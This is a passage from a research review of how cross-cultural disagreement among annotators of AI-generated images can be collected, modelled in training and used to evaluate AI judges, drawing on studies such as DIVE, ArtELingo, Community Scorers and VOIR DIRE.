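An English form is cheaper and avoids translation errors, but it excludes people who don't read English and may make the remaining annotators' answers more alike. *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005) tested the effect of language on 3,419 students in 24 countries. In each country, half the students were assigned a questionnaire in English and half one in their own language. Answers differed less between countries in English on 64 of the 68 questions, and the reduction was statistically significant for 58 of those.

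People may adapt their answers to the culture they associate with a language. Imperfect translations could also have made the countries look more different when people answered in their own languages, although separate translators checked each version by translating it back into English. The questions were about values, jobs and choosing courses, so the effect on judgments of pictures could be larger or smaller. Hall and colleagues presented all their tasks in English, so they may have underestimated the differences between regions.

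Using a second language may affect annotators' answers to questions about harm in particular. *Rethinking language, cognition and assessment in psychosis*, a review of bilingualism in psychiatry, reports that bilingual people tend to express less emotion in their weaker language and to give more weight to consequences when making moral judgments in it. An annotator in Istanbul might call a gesture "a bit rude" in English but use a much stronger word in Turkish.

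Offering the form in each annotator's first language is usually better. A project that can afford it could randomly give some people in each country the English version, as Harzing did, to measure the effect of language. It should also test the form on a few people from each group by asking them to explain each question in their own words. *Refining the Immersive Technology Evaluation Measure for Virtual Reality Clinical Skills*, a study with Arabic-speaking medical students, warns that people may interpret even simple questions differently, and that completing an English form doesn't prove they understood it as intended.

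### What comments reveal

The annotators who scored images for DIVE could also write comments. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the 5,372 comments and found several reasons for the scores that the form hadn't asked about.

- **Emotion.** Words for fear appeared 233 times, often in comments on violent images. The second largest number came from comments on images that the annotator had marked as not harmful.
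- **The prompt.** Many people judged the prompt as well as the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."
- **Drawing faults.** One annotator dismissed a distorted face as a flaw, while another thought a distorted face in a different picture showed pain.
- **Competing harms.** Nudity sometimes seemed to distract people from a stereotype in the same picture.

For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators gave violence as a reason the image was harmful. Some explained that the paint looked like blood, and one added that people would need the description to know otherwise. A person who typed the prompt would know it was paint, but someone who came across the picture online might not. Whether annotators should see the prompt therefore depends on whose reaction the developer wants to predict.

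The comments give only a partial view because annotators commented on just 16.8 percent of the images they rated, and a third of annotators never commented at all. Wang and colleagues also sought a range of experiences rather than a representative sample, so the number of comments on a theme doesn't show how common a view is in the wider population.

For one DIVE pair, which involved the n-word, every Black annotator called the image safe and every non-Black annotator called it unsafe. A majority vote would hide this split, because only about six of the roughly 32 people who judged each pair were Black. If six of 32 people were picked at random to call an image safe, the chance that they would be exactly the six Black annotators is about one in 900,000. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, even after a search through 1,000 pairs and five ethnic groups.

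Black annotators gave higher harm scores on average, so this image reversed the usual pattern. Wang and colleagues don't explain the split. The non-Black annotators may have been reacting to the slur rather than the picture, or objecting on behalf of Black people. A developer who gave more weight to the "more sensitive" group would still have to ask what that group objected to.

Most annotators (79 percent) rated harm to other people higher on average than harm to themselves. The difference was larger for White annotators, who averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others on a scale from 0 to 4, than for Black annotators, who averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The form didn't define "others," so the groups may have imagined different people. Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but their published agreement scores are lower for self (0.57) than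 for others (0.66).

### A short annotation form

The following form separates these judgments and is short enough to use for many images. The last column shows how someone in Istanbul might fill it in for picture A, in which a wedding guest makes the circle gesture.

| Question | Choices | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does this picture show? | One sentence, or "unsure" | A man in a suit making a circle with his fingers |
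| 2. Does anything in it have a special meaning where you live? | Yes (what?), no, unsure | Yes, the gesture is an insult |
| 3. Does the picture bother you? | Not at all, a little, a lot, unsure | Not at all |
| 4. Would it bother other people where you live? | Almost nobody, some people (who?), most people, unsure | Some people, such as my parents |
| 5. What is the main reason for your answers to 3 and 4? | Something shown, its meaning, something missing, a drawing fault, other, unsure | Its meaning |

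A single question about harm wouldn't reveal that this annotator knows the insult but doesn't mind the picture. The choice "something missing" comes from Qadri and colleagues' workshops, where people also noticed what pictures left out. A Sri Lankan participant, for instance, pointed out that none of the images showed a beach, although the country is an island.

Annotators should answer the questions before seeing the prompt, then say whether the picture matches it. If they are comparing two pictures, they should still choose one before describing either. Asking about meaning may also lead people to look for something objectionable, so half the annotators could answer question 3 first. The instructions should ask for the annotator's own view and say whether to look things up. Some of Hall and colleagues' annotators searched Google for pictures, while others relied on experience.

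"Unsure" needs to remain a separate answer in the analysis. Suppose 40 of 100 people say a gesture has a special meaning, 20 say it doesn't, and 40 are unsure. Dropping the unsure answers raises the share who say it has one from 40 to 67 percent.

Some reactions are hard to put into words. When Qadri and colleagues asked why a picture seemed wrong, several participants could only say that it had a certain "vibe" or "energy". Talking with others helped participants notice more, and sometimes changed their minds. A project could therefore have annotators fill in the form alone, hold a group discussion, and then have them answer again, keeping both sets of answers.

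### Pay and distress

Hourly pay suits a form with written answers, because pay per picture rewards people for choosing "not at all" and moving on. Yerukola and colleagues paid $12 an hour for NORMVIZ. At that rate and one minute per form, answers from 94 people in each of two countries would cost about $38 per picture, or $38,000 for 1,000 pictures, before platform fees. With five people per country, 1,000 pictures would cost $2,000. A developer could start with five people per country and recruit 94 only for pictures where the first answers suggest a difference.

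Fair pay across countries is harder to define. Hall and colleagues based hourly pay on a living wage in each country. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees for the same kind of hour-long workshop, a roughly 16-fold difference at the exchange rate of the time. Living costs are lower in India, but by a smaller factor. Projects could set a single international minimum and pay more where living costs are higher, which would at least prevent the people whose knowledge they most need from being paid the least.

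Questions about harm can upset people. The DIVE study warned annotators about violent and sexual images and included up to 30 minutes of paid time for breaks. The burden may fall unevenly, since finding out whether a picture insults a group requires showing it to many of the group's members. Annotators should be able to skip a picture without losing pay. The dataset should record skips separately from "unsure", because otherwise the reactions of the people most upset by a picture would be missing from the results.

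### What to release

Many projects combine the labels for each item before publishing them, but other researchers studying disagreement need every individual answer, with a code that stays the same for each annotator throughout the dataset. Without the codes, a researcher could mistake a few people's habits for a reliable result. When Pandita and colleagues simulated toxicity ratings and accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, several measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to detect a difference between models.

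The release should also include the exact questions in every language, the recruitment rules, the entry test and the "unsure" answers. Answers that failed a quality check can stay in the data, marked as failed, so that other researchers can see whether they came from careless annotators or from a minority who answered consistently.

These details can compromise annotators' privacy. DIVE has 637 annotators, an average of about 21 for each combination of gender, generation and ethnicity. If the dataset also listed five religions and ten home towns, each group of 21 would be divided among 50 possible combinations, and many annotators would be identifiable. Comments can also identify people, for example by mentioning an employer or an illness.

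A public version of the dataset could give only each annotator's country and broad age group, and merge any category with fewer than ten people. Researchers who need to know annotators' religion or region could apply for access under an agreement not to identify anyone. Each dataset should use new annotator codes, unrelated to accounts on the recruiting platform, so that nobody can link a person's answers about religious pictures to their answers in another study.

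## How can a model be trained on labels that disagree?

Even when a dataset records who gave each answer, training can lose the disagreement because the usual objective fits one score to each picture. Researchers have proposed several other objectives, and the right choice depends on what the model should do when people disagree.

### Three aims

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three aims for pluralistic alignment, which means training and testing models to represent several conflicting sets of values instead of one average. They wrote mainly about language models but expected the aims to apply to images too.

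An "Overton pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree with it, or if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive. A vision-language model can do this in one sentence by giving both meanings of the circle gesture and the countries where each applies. A text-to-image model would have to return several pictures, because in any one picture the wedding guest either makes the gesture or doesn't. If 30 percent of its pictures suit a minority, a set of four independent pictures has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of including at least one that does.

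A "steerable" model reflects a group or value that the user names. Someone might ask for "a wedding guest, for a card to my family in Izmir", and one picture would then be enough. Rastogi and colleagues include this kind of steering in their definition of pluralistic alignment for text-to-image models. But a change in the picture doesn't show that the steering worked. A generator that responds to "Izmir" by putting the guest in a fez has drawn a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about text models, which can react to a group's name without representing the group faithfully.

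A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. This definition is clear enough for a survey question but less clear for an image generator, because annotators choose between pictures and don't make them. If 30 percent of people object to a gesture, one version of a distributional generator would make 30 percent of its pictures to suit them. But a person in that group would still get a picture made for the majority 70 percent of the time. Distributional models seem more useful for simulating a population's answers than for serving someone who wants one picture.

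The aims can also conflict. If one person in a hundred holds a reasonable but unusual reading, an Overton pluralistic model should always mention it, while a distributional model should give it once in a hundred answers.

Ordinary preference tuning seems to make language models match the distribution of people's answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and people's answers to survey questions, where 0 means the two match. Gemma's distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before tuning to 0.51 after. The distance also rose for nearly all the other models they tested.

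### Predicting the spread of answers

A landscape with a ruined city illustrates how different training objectives handle split labels. The painting is in ArtELingo, a collection of emotion labels for artworks. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that 80 percent of the Arabic-language annotators chose awe for it, while all the Chinese-language annotators chose contentment. Suppose five people answered in each language and the remaining Arabic-language annotator chose contentment. A developer training a vision-language model to describe how the painting makes people feel would then have four labels for awe and six for contentment.

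If 60 percent of annotators label an image "contentment" and 40 percent label it "awe", a majority vote keeps only "contentment". Training can have the same effect without a vote if the model earns a point whenever its answer matches the label of a randomly chosen annotator. A model that always answers "contentment" earns 0.60 points on average, while one that gives the two answers in the same proportions as the annotators earns only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). The reward therefore pushes the model to give the majority's answer every time.

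The log score avoids this. The model assigns a probability to each emotion, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the annotator chose. If 40 percent of annotators choose one emotion and 60 percent choose another, predicting those shares scores −0.67 on average, while predicting 5 and 95 percent scores −1.23. No forecast has a higher average score than the true shares. This method needs several labels per picture but no information about the annotators.

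A forecast of 40 and 60 percent doesn't identify who would feel awe. A developer who can show only one answer therefore learns that people disagree, but not which answer to show each person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that reward models could also predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. A developer could then rank pictures by a low point in the range and avoid those that some people probably dislike. Because choices don't record how strongly anyone feels, the width of the range depends partly on assumptions built into the model.

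### A separate prediction for each person or group

Another approach is to predict each annotator's label separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained text classifiers that share most of their layers but have a separate output for each annotator. Each output learns only from its own annotator's labels, and training minimises the total error across all outputs. For the painting, the model would have ten outputs, four predicting awe and six predicting contentment. The developer could still take a vote after training, and could change the voting rule without retraining.

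*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) develops this idea with a system that predicts how individual annotators would answer and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury. A jury of Arabic-language annotators would probably answer "awe", and one of Chinese-language annotators "contentment". The developer has to choose the jury openly, whereas in ordinary training the mix of annotators depends on whom the recruiting platform happens to supply.

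The method needs many labels from each person. When data is scarce, Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping jurors by a characteristic such as nationality. ArtELingo's labels would have to be grouped by language, because the dataset records the language of each label but not who gave it. A model with one output per language would learn 100 percent contentment for Chinese and 80 percent awe for Arabic, with the Arabic-language annotator who felt content represented only in the remaining 20 percent.

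*Personalize at Test Time* reduces the data needed by assuming that everyone cares about the same visual qualities to different degrees. The researchers compressed about 500 attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, into 50 dimensions and trained a model to score images on each. A user's score for an image is then

user's score = weight₁ × dimension₁ + … + weight₅₀ × dimension₅₀

Only the weights differ between users, and training fits them to each user's past choices using the Bradley-Terry rule. Each weight is the sum of a shared value and a personal deviation. Training keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices support a larger one, which helps users who have made few choices.

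For Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 past choices, this formula predicted 77.1 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for a single set of weights for everybody. Individual taste therefore explains a good deal that an average misses. Some of it may be cultural. A researcher could test this by adding a deviation for each country to the formula and checking whether it improved predictions for new users, but would need data other than Pick-a-Pic's. The attributes also mostly describe how a picture looks, so they might not capture an objection to a hand gesture.

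### Hidden types of preference

Annotators may fall into groups that nobody recorded. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for such groups in the annotators' choices. It treats every output as a point in a space and assumes that each person has an ideal point there and tends to choose whichever output is closer to it.

Imagine a line running from calm, at 0, to grandeur, at 1. A caption calling the ruined city peaceful sits at 0.2 and a caption calling it awe-inspiring sits at 0.8. Someone whose ideal is 0.9 will probably choose the second caption, because its squared distance from the ideal is 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the first. PAL describes each person's ideal as a mixture of a few typical ideals, or prototypes:

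person's ideal = w₁ × prototype₁ + … + w_K × prototype_K

Each person's weights add up to 1. With prototypes at 0.1 and 0.9, a person with equal weights has an ideal of 0.5 and can't decide between the captions. During training, the developer fits the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights together. For a new user, the developer keeps the space and prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which requires fewer choices from that user.

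PAL doesn't require data on anyone's country or language, but it does require an ID for each person and many choices per ID. Ten annotators with one label each wouldn't be enough. In simulations with too few choices per person, assuming several types of people gave worse predictions than assuming one.

To test the method on images, the team added colour filters to Pick-a-Pic images and simulated two groups of users who preferred different filters. When the groups were most divided, PAL predicted 95.2 percent of choices correctly, compared with 75.4 percent for a model with a single preference for all users. On the original Pick-a-Pic data, PAL predicted 71.1 percent correctly, about the same as PickScore's 71.9 percent, with a much smaller network. But PAL needed only one prototype to do this, so the test gave no evidence that real users fall into hidden types.

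Chen and colleagues blame the dataset. More than one user had labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of these, or 5.6 percent. They disagreed on none of the 1,453 such pairs in the test set. The team suspects that strict instructions made the labels uniform. That could be true of HPD v2 or ImageReward, but Pick-a-Pic only asked people which image they preferred. Agreement this high is also hard to reconcile with Kirstain and colleagues' finding that outsiders matched users' choices only 68 percent of the time. The repeated pairs may be unusual, or data cleaning may have removed conflicting labels. Either way, Pick-a-Pic records too little disagreement to be a good dataset for finding cultural types.

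### Beliefs behind the labels

Li and colleagues combine hidden types with recorded groups. Their method, published in November 2026, trains a vision-language model to list up to four beliefs that people might hold about a picture, along with how common each belief is, which annotators tend to hold it, and how they would answer. For the ruined city, the list included people who wonder about its history and feel awe, and people who see a peaceful view and feel content.

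Training has to decide which belief should learn from each label. It uses Bayes' rule:

credit to a belief ∝ share of people who hold it × share of its holders with the annotator's language × chance that a holder gives this label

Suppose the model currently estimates that 40 percent of people hold the history belief and 60 percent hold the peaceful belief. It also estimates that everyone in the history group answers in Arabic, with 90 percent choosing awe and 10 percent contentment. In the peaceful group, it estimates that one in six people answers in Arabic and 90 percent of those choose contentment. For the Arabic-language annotator who chose contentment, the history belief gets a weight of 0.4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the peaceful belief gets 0.6 × 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about 69 percent of the credit goes to the peaceful belief. Training by language alone would have treated this person as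 a slightly unusual Arabic speaker.

A model may never list a rare belief, and then it can't learn that the belief exists. So during training, the model also writes lists after being given a few real labels, and it learns from these lists only if they predict other people's labels well. In use, it is given only the picture and the question.

The table gives results on ArtELingo for two sizes of the same starting model. Each score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual answers in each language, averaged over the languages, so lower is better.

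| Training method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.677 | 0.572 |
| Reward for matching one label | 0.444 | 0.453 |
| Learning the pooled shares | 0.334 | 0.316 |
| Log-score reward | 0.325 | 0.320 |
| Log-score reward, with the annotator's language | 0.320 | 0.344 |
| Distribution of opinions within each language | 0.323 | 0.318 |
| Belief lists | 0.304 | 0.302 |

Belief lists did best, but they improved on the strongest alternative by only 5 percent for the smaller model and 4 percent for the larger one. The paper's largest gain, 44 percent, came from written survey questions. Training with belief lists also let the model generate more text, up to 13,600 words and word fragments per question at each step, compared with about 4,100 for the other methods that used rewards.

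Most of the benefit came from switching to predicting shares. Giving the model the annotator's language added almost nothing, and made the larger model's predictions worse. This may be partly because each painting has few labels per language, so the "actual" answers are rough estimates and even a perfect model would score above 0.

The trained model still makes errors, as it did with the ruined city. It predicted that 41 percent of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, about half the true figure. It also estimated that 37 percent of people held a belief that leads to sadness, although nobody had chosen sadness. The written beliefs are guesses that help predict labels, and nobody asked the annotators whether they held them.

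To test whether the method can find real groups, the team simulated people who picked objects by known rules, such as "choose the red one". The group labels matched the rules only 70 percent of the time. The method still recovered the groups almost perfectly, and its divergence for the rarest group was 0.018, compared with 0.361 for the best method that relied on labels alone. In a separate test without the credit rule, group labels no longer improved the predictions at all. The method therefore works when people follow a few clear rules and give enough evidence of them, but feelings about paintings may not follow such clear rules.

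### One scorer per community

A developer can train a separate model for each community instead of one model for everybody. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), also from November, did this with three disability organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third little people in the United States.

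Each organisation had already collected 400 photographs, with detailed descriptions, showing how its members wanted to be seen. The researchers gave 100 descriptions from each collection to three image generators, which produced about 300 images per community. One representative from each organisation rated its images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The representatives gave each image a single overall rating because they had found it hard to compare different kinds of failure, such as a picture that made a disabled adult look like a child and one that left out the disability.

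The team used about 70 percent of each representative's ratings to train a copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small vision-language model, and the rest to choose the best version. They tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community, made from simpler prompts such as "A blind person cooking" and rated by the same representatives. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the images. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Without ties, 0.50 means the two sets agree on the order of 75 percent of image pairs, and 0.22 means they agree on 61 percent.

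| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match to prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general preference) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ² (match to prompt, by questions) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (match to prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without community ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
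| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The standard metrics mostly failed to predict the representatives' ratings. HPSv2 was almost useless for predicting those from the Kenyan organisation of people of short stature, so a few hundred relevant ratings were more useful than HPD v2's much larger set of general ones. Each Community Scorer also clearly outperformed the same model without training.

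The Community Scorers' advantage over the best standard metrics is less certain. They ranked images better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For vision impairment in Kenya, the next-best metric was CAIRE, which scored only 0.05 lower.

The scorers may also have learned to recognise the weakest generator's style instead of learning what each community wanted. The test images came from the same three generators as the training images, and the researchers had chosen those generators because their quality varied, so a scorer that recognised the weakest one would rank many test images correctly. The standard metrics could not have learned to do this. Testing each scorer on images from a fourth generator would help show what it had learned, as would testing it on another community's ratings.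 If the scorer trained in the United States predicted the Kenyan ratings of people of short stature as well as the Kenyan scorer did, much of what it had learned wouldn't be specific to one community.

The researchers also used the scorers as filters that let through only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 percent of the images that representatives had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20 to 50 percent of those images, and 69 to 90 percent of the images rated 4 or 5.

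### Can one person speak for a community?

Each community's ratings all came from one person. The researchers argue that this person had the authority to speak for the community because the organisation chose them and they consulted others first. The Kenyan organisation for vision impairment, which represents more than 3,000 learners, began with a workshop for 16 people. Its representative then visited urban and rural schools, and more than 50 people helped make and review the photographs. After three months, the representative could clearly explain the shared priorities, such as showing blind students with their hands correctly placed on a device, in class with sighted classmates.

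Unlike collecting 50 separate opinions, this process lets people persuade each other, so the result is a considered position rather than an average of first reactions. It also gives the community control over what counts as a good picture, which crowdworkers paid by the image rarely have.

Nobody else in the community rated the generated images, so the study can't show how well the representative's ratings match those of other members. Consultation about photographs doesn't settle every question a strange generated image might raise. An organisation that campaigns for education and jobs may prefer pictures of successful students, while some of its members would like to see blind people who are bored, annoyed or unemployed. If so, the scorer would leave out those members' view before training began.

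The choice of representative can matter a lot, as the ruined city example shows. If the five Arabic-language annotators formed a community and picked one of themselves at random, there would be a one in five chance that their scorer learned the label "contentment", even though the other four disagreed. A good consultation would make this less likely, but the finished scorer would look equally confident either way.

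Even one person's ratings vary. The Kenyan representative for vision impairment rated some images again six months later. Agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large differences more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with the representative on new images was 0.24. Some second ratings were lower because the representative noticed mistakes they had missed the first time, such as a blindfold on a blind person.

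Having twenty other members rate the same 100 test images, without seeing the representative's ratings, would answer much of the objection. If the representative agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, using one rater would be reasonable. If the members split into two camps, the community would need two scorers, or a decision about which one to use.

### Unstated expectations

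*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, July 2026) describes a reward model trained to detect details that viewers expect but the prompt leaves out, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Chang and Chen trained it on pairs of images from CULTURALFRAMES, a dataset by Nayak and colleagues with prompts about ten countries. In each pair, human annotators had given one image a higher score.

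The reward model starts from another small vision-language model, Phi-3.5-vision, and adds two things to the ordinary design. The first is a fixed instruction to consider family, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. The second is an extra layer that uses the early, detailed representation of the image again before the model gives a score, since later layers can lose information about small objects. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule.

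The model picked the preferred image in 83.5 percent of pairs. VQAScore, which uses a larger model to check whether the image matches the prompt, reached 76.8 percent, GPT-4o 72.5, PickScore 68.0 and CLIPScore 52.6. The model's accuracy fell to 74.7 percent without the instruction and to 81.1 without the extra layer. But the model was trained with the instruction, so removing it only for the test may exaggerate its importance.

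The model's lead over the other metrics probably overstates how much better it understands culture, because it had trained on pairs from the same dataset and the others hadn't. Only about 15 percent of the 3,323 pairs, or roughly 500, were used for testing, so the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If pairs from the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, the result would overstate how well the model does on new prompts.

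This reward model also does little to preserve disagreement. It can score a German and an Indian prompt differently, but it gives the same score for every Indian viewer. Chang and Chen removed about 9 percent of the pairs because the human scores were too close, and some of those scores may have been close because people really disagreed. A model trained this way could learn to penalise every Hindu wedding without a fire, including Tamil Nadu's self-respect weddings. This approach helps when annotators don't know a custom, but not when people who know the custom disagree about it.

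### Which methods have changed the images?

Better predictions change what people see only when a developer uses them to make or select pictures. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) produced a new image generator. They worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal for two years on pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, then reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people compared pairs of generated images, judging each pair on up to three of the criteria.

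The team used about 35,500 of these judgments to tune Stable Diffusion XL by direct preference optimisation. This method adjusts the generator without a reward model, making chosen images more likely than rejected ones. It needs one winner per pair, so if someone preferred the left image for safety but the right one for comfort and inclusivity, the team recorded a win for the right image and discarded the vote for safety. The team did not use neutral answers in training.

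Participants then compared pictures from the tuned and original generators. They preferred the tuned one about 700 times and the original about 300 times, but gave a neutral answer about 1,100 times, more than half the total. The tuned generator drew clearer paths and more seats, but didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages, which some minorities need most. Two people who joined after the group had agreed on the criteria showed no clear preference for the tuned pictures. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes this project, treats the neutral answers as possible grounds for more discussion and not simply as a failure of training.

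*Personalize at Test Time* adjusts an image generator's starting noise, without retraining the generator, to raise the score from a user's personal reward model. The resulting images beat the ordinary generator's in 63.0 percent of comparisons. For text, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained even a small language model to include several perspectives in one answer, which a vision-language model could also learn to do.

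| Study | Whose views it keeps apart | What it improved or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (PAL) | Hidden types of user | Predicted choices |
| Li and colleagues | Beliefs, linked to language | Predicted emotions |
| Chang and Chen | None, apart from the country in the prompt | Predicted choices |
| *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* | Three communities | Selection of finished images |
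| *Personalize at Test Time* | Individual users | Images, through the starting noise |
| Mushkani and colleagues | None after the vote | Images, through a tuned generator |

None of these studies both kept cultural groups separate and changed how a generator draws, though Community Scorers came closest. A developer could already generate ten pictures, score them with the scorer for whichever community the user names, and show the best one. Adjusting the noise to raise that score would be a stronger method, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising a score this way can change a person's apparent race. Community members who supplied none of the training ratings should judge the pictures, because a higher score might only result from a weakness in the scorer.

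## Can AI judges and benchmarks represent more than one culture's reading?

Asking community members to judge every new picture is slow and expensive, so developers often use AI judges, models that rate or compare outputs in place of people. To check an AI judge, they usually measure how closely its ratings match those of human annotators. As with GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, a judge can match annotators well on average but match one group poorly.

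### Two panels and six AI judges

*Jury Duty* tested AI judges with VOIR DIRE, a set of 626 generated images of food, clothes and buildings. Half show American subjects and half mainland Chinese ones, in matched pairs such as a festive meal from each country. Each image comes with an evaluative question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers looked for subjects like convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in mainland China with fresh, reliable meals.

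Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered the questions. Both groups also placed the images almost identically on a scale from Chinese to American, so they evidently recognised what they were looking at. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' average evaluation ratings was −0.12, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. The averages differed by 1.77 points per image, and by 2.89 for Chinese food.

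The overall correlation is negative because each pool preferred pictures of its own culture. On average, the Americans rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese annotators rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within groups of similar images, the correlations were positive, from 0.04 to 0.39, so the pools didn't simply have opposite tastes. The preference for their own culture may also explain part of the high agreement within each pool. Five people who all favour American pictures will have a high alpha even if they rank those pictures differently.

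Six AI judges available in spring 2026 then rated the same images. Three came from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table shows how many points their ratings were from each pool's average.

| Images | Distance from the American pool | Distance from the Chinese pool |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
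| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images the judges were much closer to the Chinese pool, mainly because they rarely gave low ratings. Depending on the judge, only 6 to 16 percent of ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 images that the American pool rated 2 or less on average, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 only 10 to 24 percent of the time. A judge that avoids low ratings ends up closer to the more lenient pool, and across the images the judges tended to be closer to whichever pool gave the higher rating.

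A judge that gave every picture a 4 would show the same pattern, so these results are poor evidence that the models have learned Chinese tastes. The developer's home country made little difference; judges from American companies leaned toward the Chinese pool by about 0.10 points less.

Ten annotators is also a very small sample. They all joined through university social media groups and knew both cultures well. Five people can agree with one another and still be unusual for their country. The form may also have increased their differences, because annotators asked how Chinese or American an image looks could infer what the study was comparing.

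The researchers deliberately included contested images, on which the pools were likely to split. Both pools gave high averages to 227 images and low averages to 39, and the other 360 were contested. The correlation of −0.12 therefore doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree about ordinary pictures. In a check with 60 real photographs, the pools' ratings were about as weakly related as they were for generated images of the same subjects, which gives some reassurance about using generated images. The judges still leaned toward the Chinese pool on photographs of Chinese subjects, but by 0.18 points instead of 0.44.

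### Persona prompts and example ratings

An obvious remedy is a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a member of a named group. The VOIR DIRE researchers tried short personas, asking for the view of "a typical American person" or its Chinese equivalent, and longer ones that matched the annotators' age and social media habits. They measured the effect on a scale from −1 (the Chinese pool's average) to 1 (the American pool's average).

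On Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35 over all the prompts and −0.20 with an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching 0.13. The prompt's language (English or Chinese) and the persona's length made almost no difference. Matching the persona to the culture shown in an image helped somewhat, as the judges were then 0.81 points from that culture's pool, compared with 1.09 points when the persona didn't match.

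*Jury Duty* attributes the tilt that remained under an American persona to a default to one culture's norms, which it treats as a separate failure from the reluctance to give low ratings. The data don't clearly separate the two. Even the most effective American personas produced low ratings only 22 to 27 percent of the time on images that the Americans had rated 2 or less, so the reluctance persisted and could account for the remaining tilt. A better test would use many Chinese images that the Chinese pool had rated lower than the American pool had. If the judges still sided with the Chinese pool, reluctance to give low ratings couldn't be the reason.

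The researchers also showed each judge five example images rated by one of the pools, one for each point on the scale. This worsened the tilt on Chinese images from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The judges gave more 5s but no more 1s and 2s. It hardly mattered whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese people, and adding examples to an American persona undid about half of the persona's effect. Five examples spread evenly over the scale may be too few to show what a group dislikes.

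Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, found a more basic weakness in personas. The study compared models' answers with those of people who had low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss. Describing blurred vision in the prompt didn't change how well any of 14 models recognised what was in a photograph, even though the models could estimate the effect of blur when asked. Blurring the photograph itself made recognition worse, as it does for people. The personas never did better than simple rules based on the facts in them, and they erased real differences between individuals.

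Cultural personas, which Chen didn't test, may have a similar weakness. A model told to answer as a guest from Izmir may know that the circle gesture is an insult there and still not notice a small hand making it at the edge of a wedding picture. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026) adds that when personas produce different answers, the differences may come from superficial wording or stereotypes. To rule this out, a developer has to compare the answers with those of real people from the group, as the VOIR DIRE researchers did.

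Local context seems to matter for recognising offence. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge without regional context rated locally offensive content 0.82 points less harmful on a 0–10 scale than judges with the relevant regional persona.

### Ten countries and ten sets of pictures

CULTURALFRAMES covers more countries and many more annotators than VOIR DIRE. Nayak and colleagues wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four generators produced 3,637 images from these prompts. Each country had at least 25 annotators, and three of them rated each image for that country.

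Annotators scored each image 1 if it matched the prompt completely, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. For any score below 1, they said whether the image missed something the prompt stated, something they expected though the prompt didn't state it, or both. Images missed expectations at least partly 44 percent of the time. Of these misses, 68 percent involved a stated expectation and 49 percent an unstated one.

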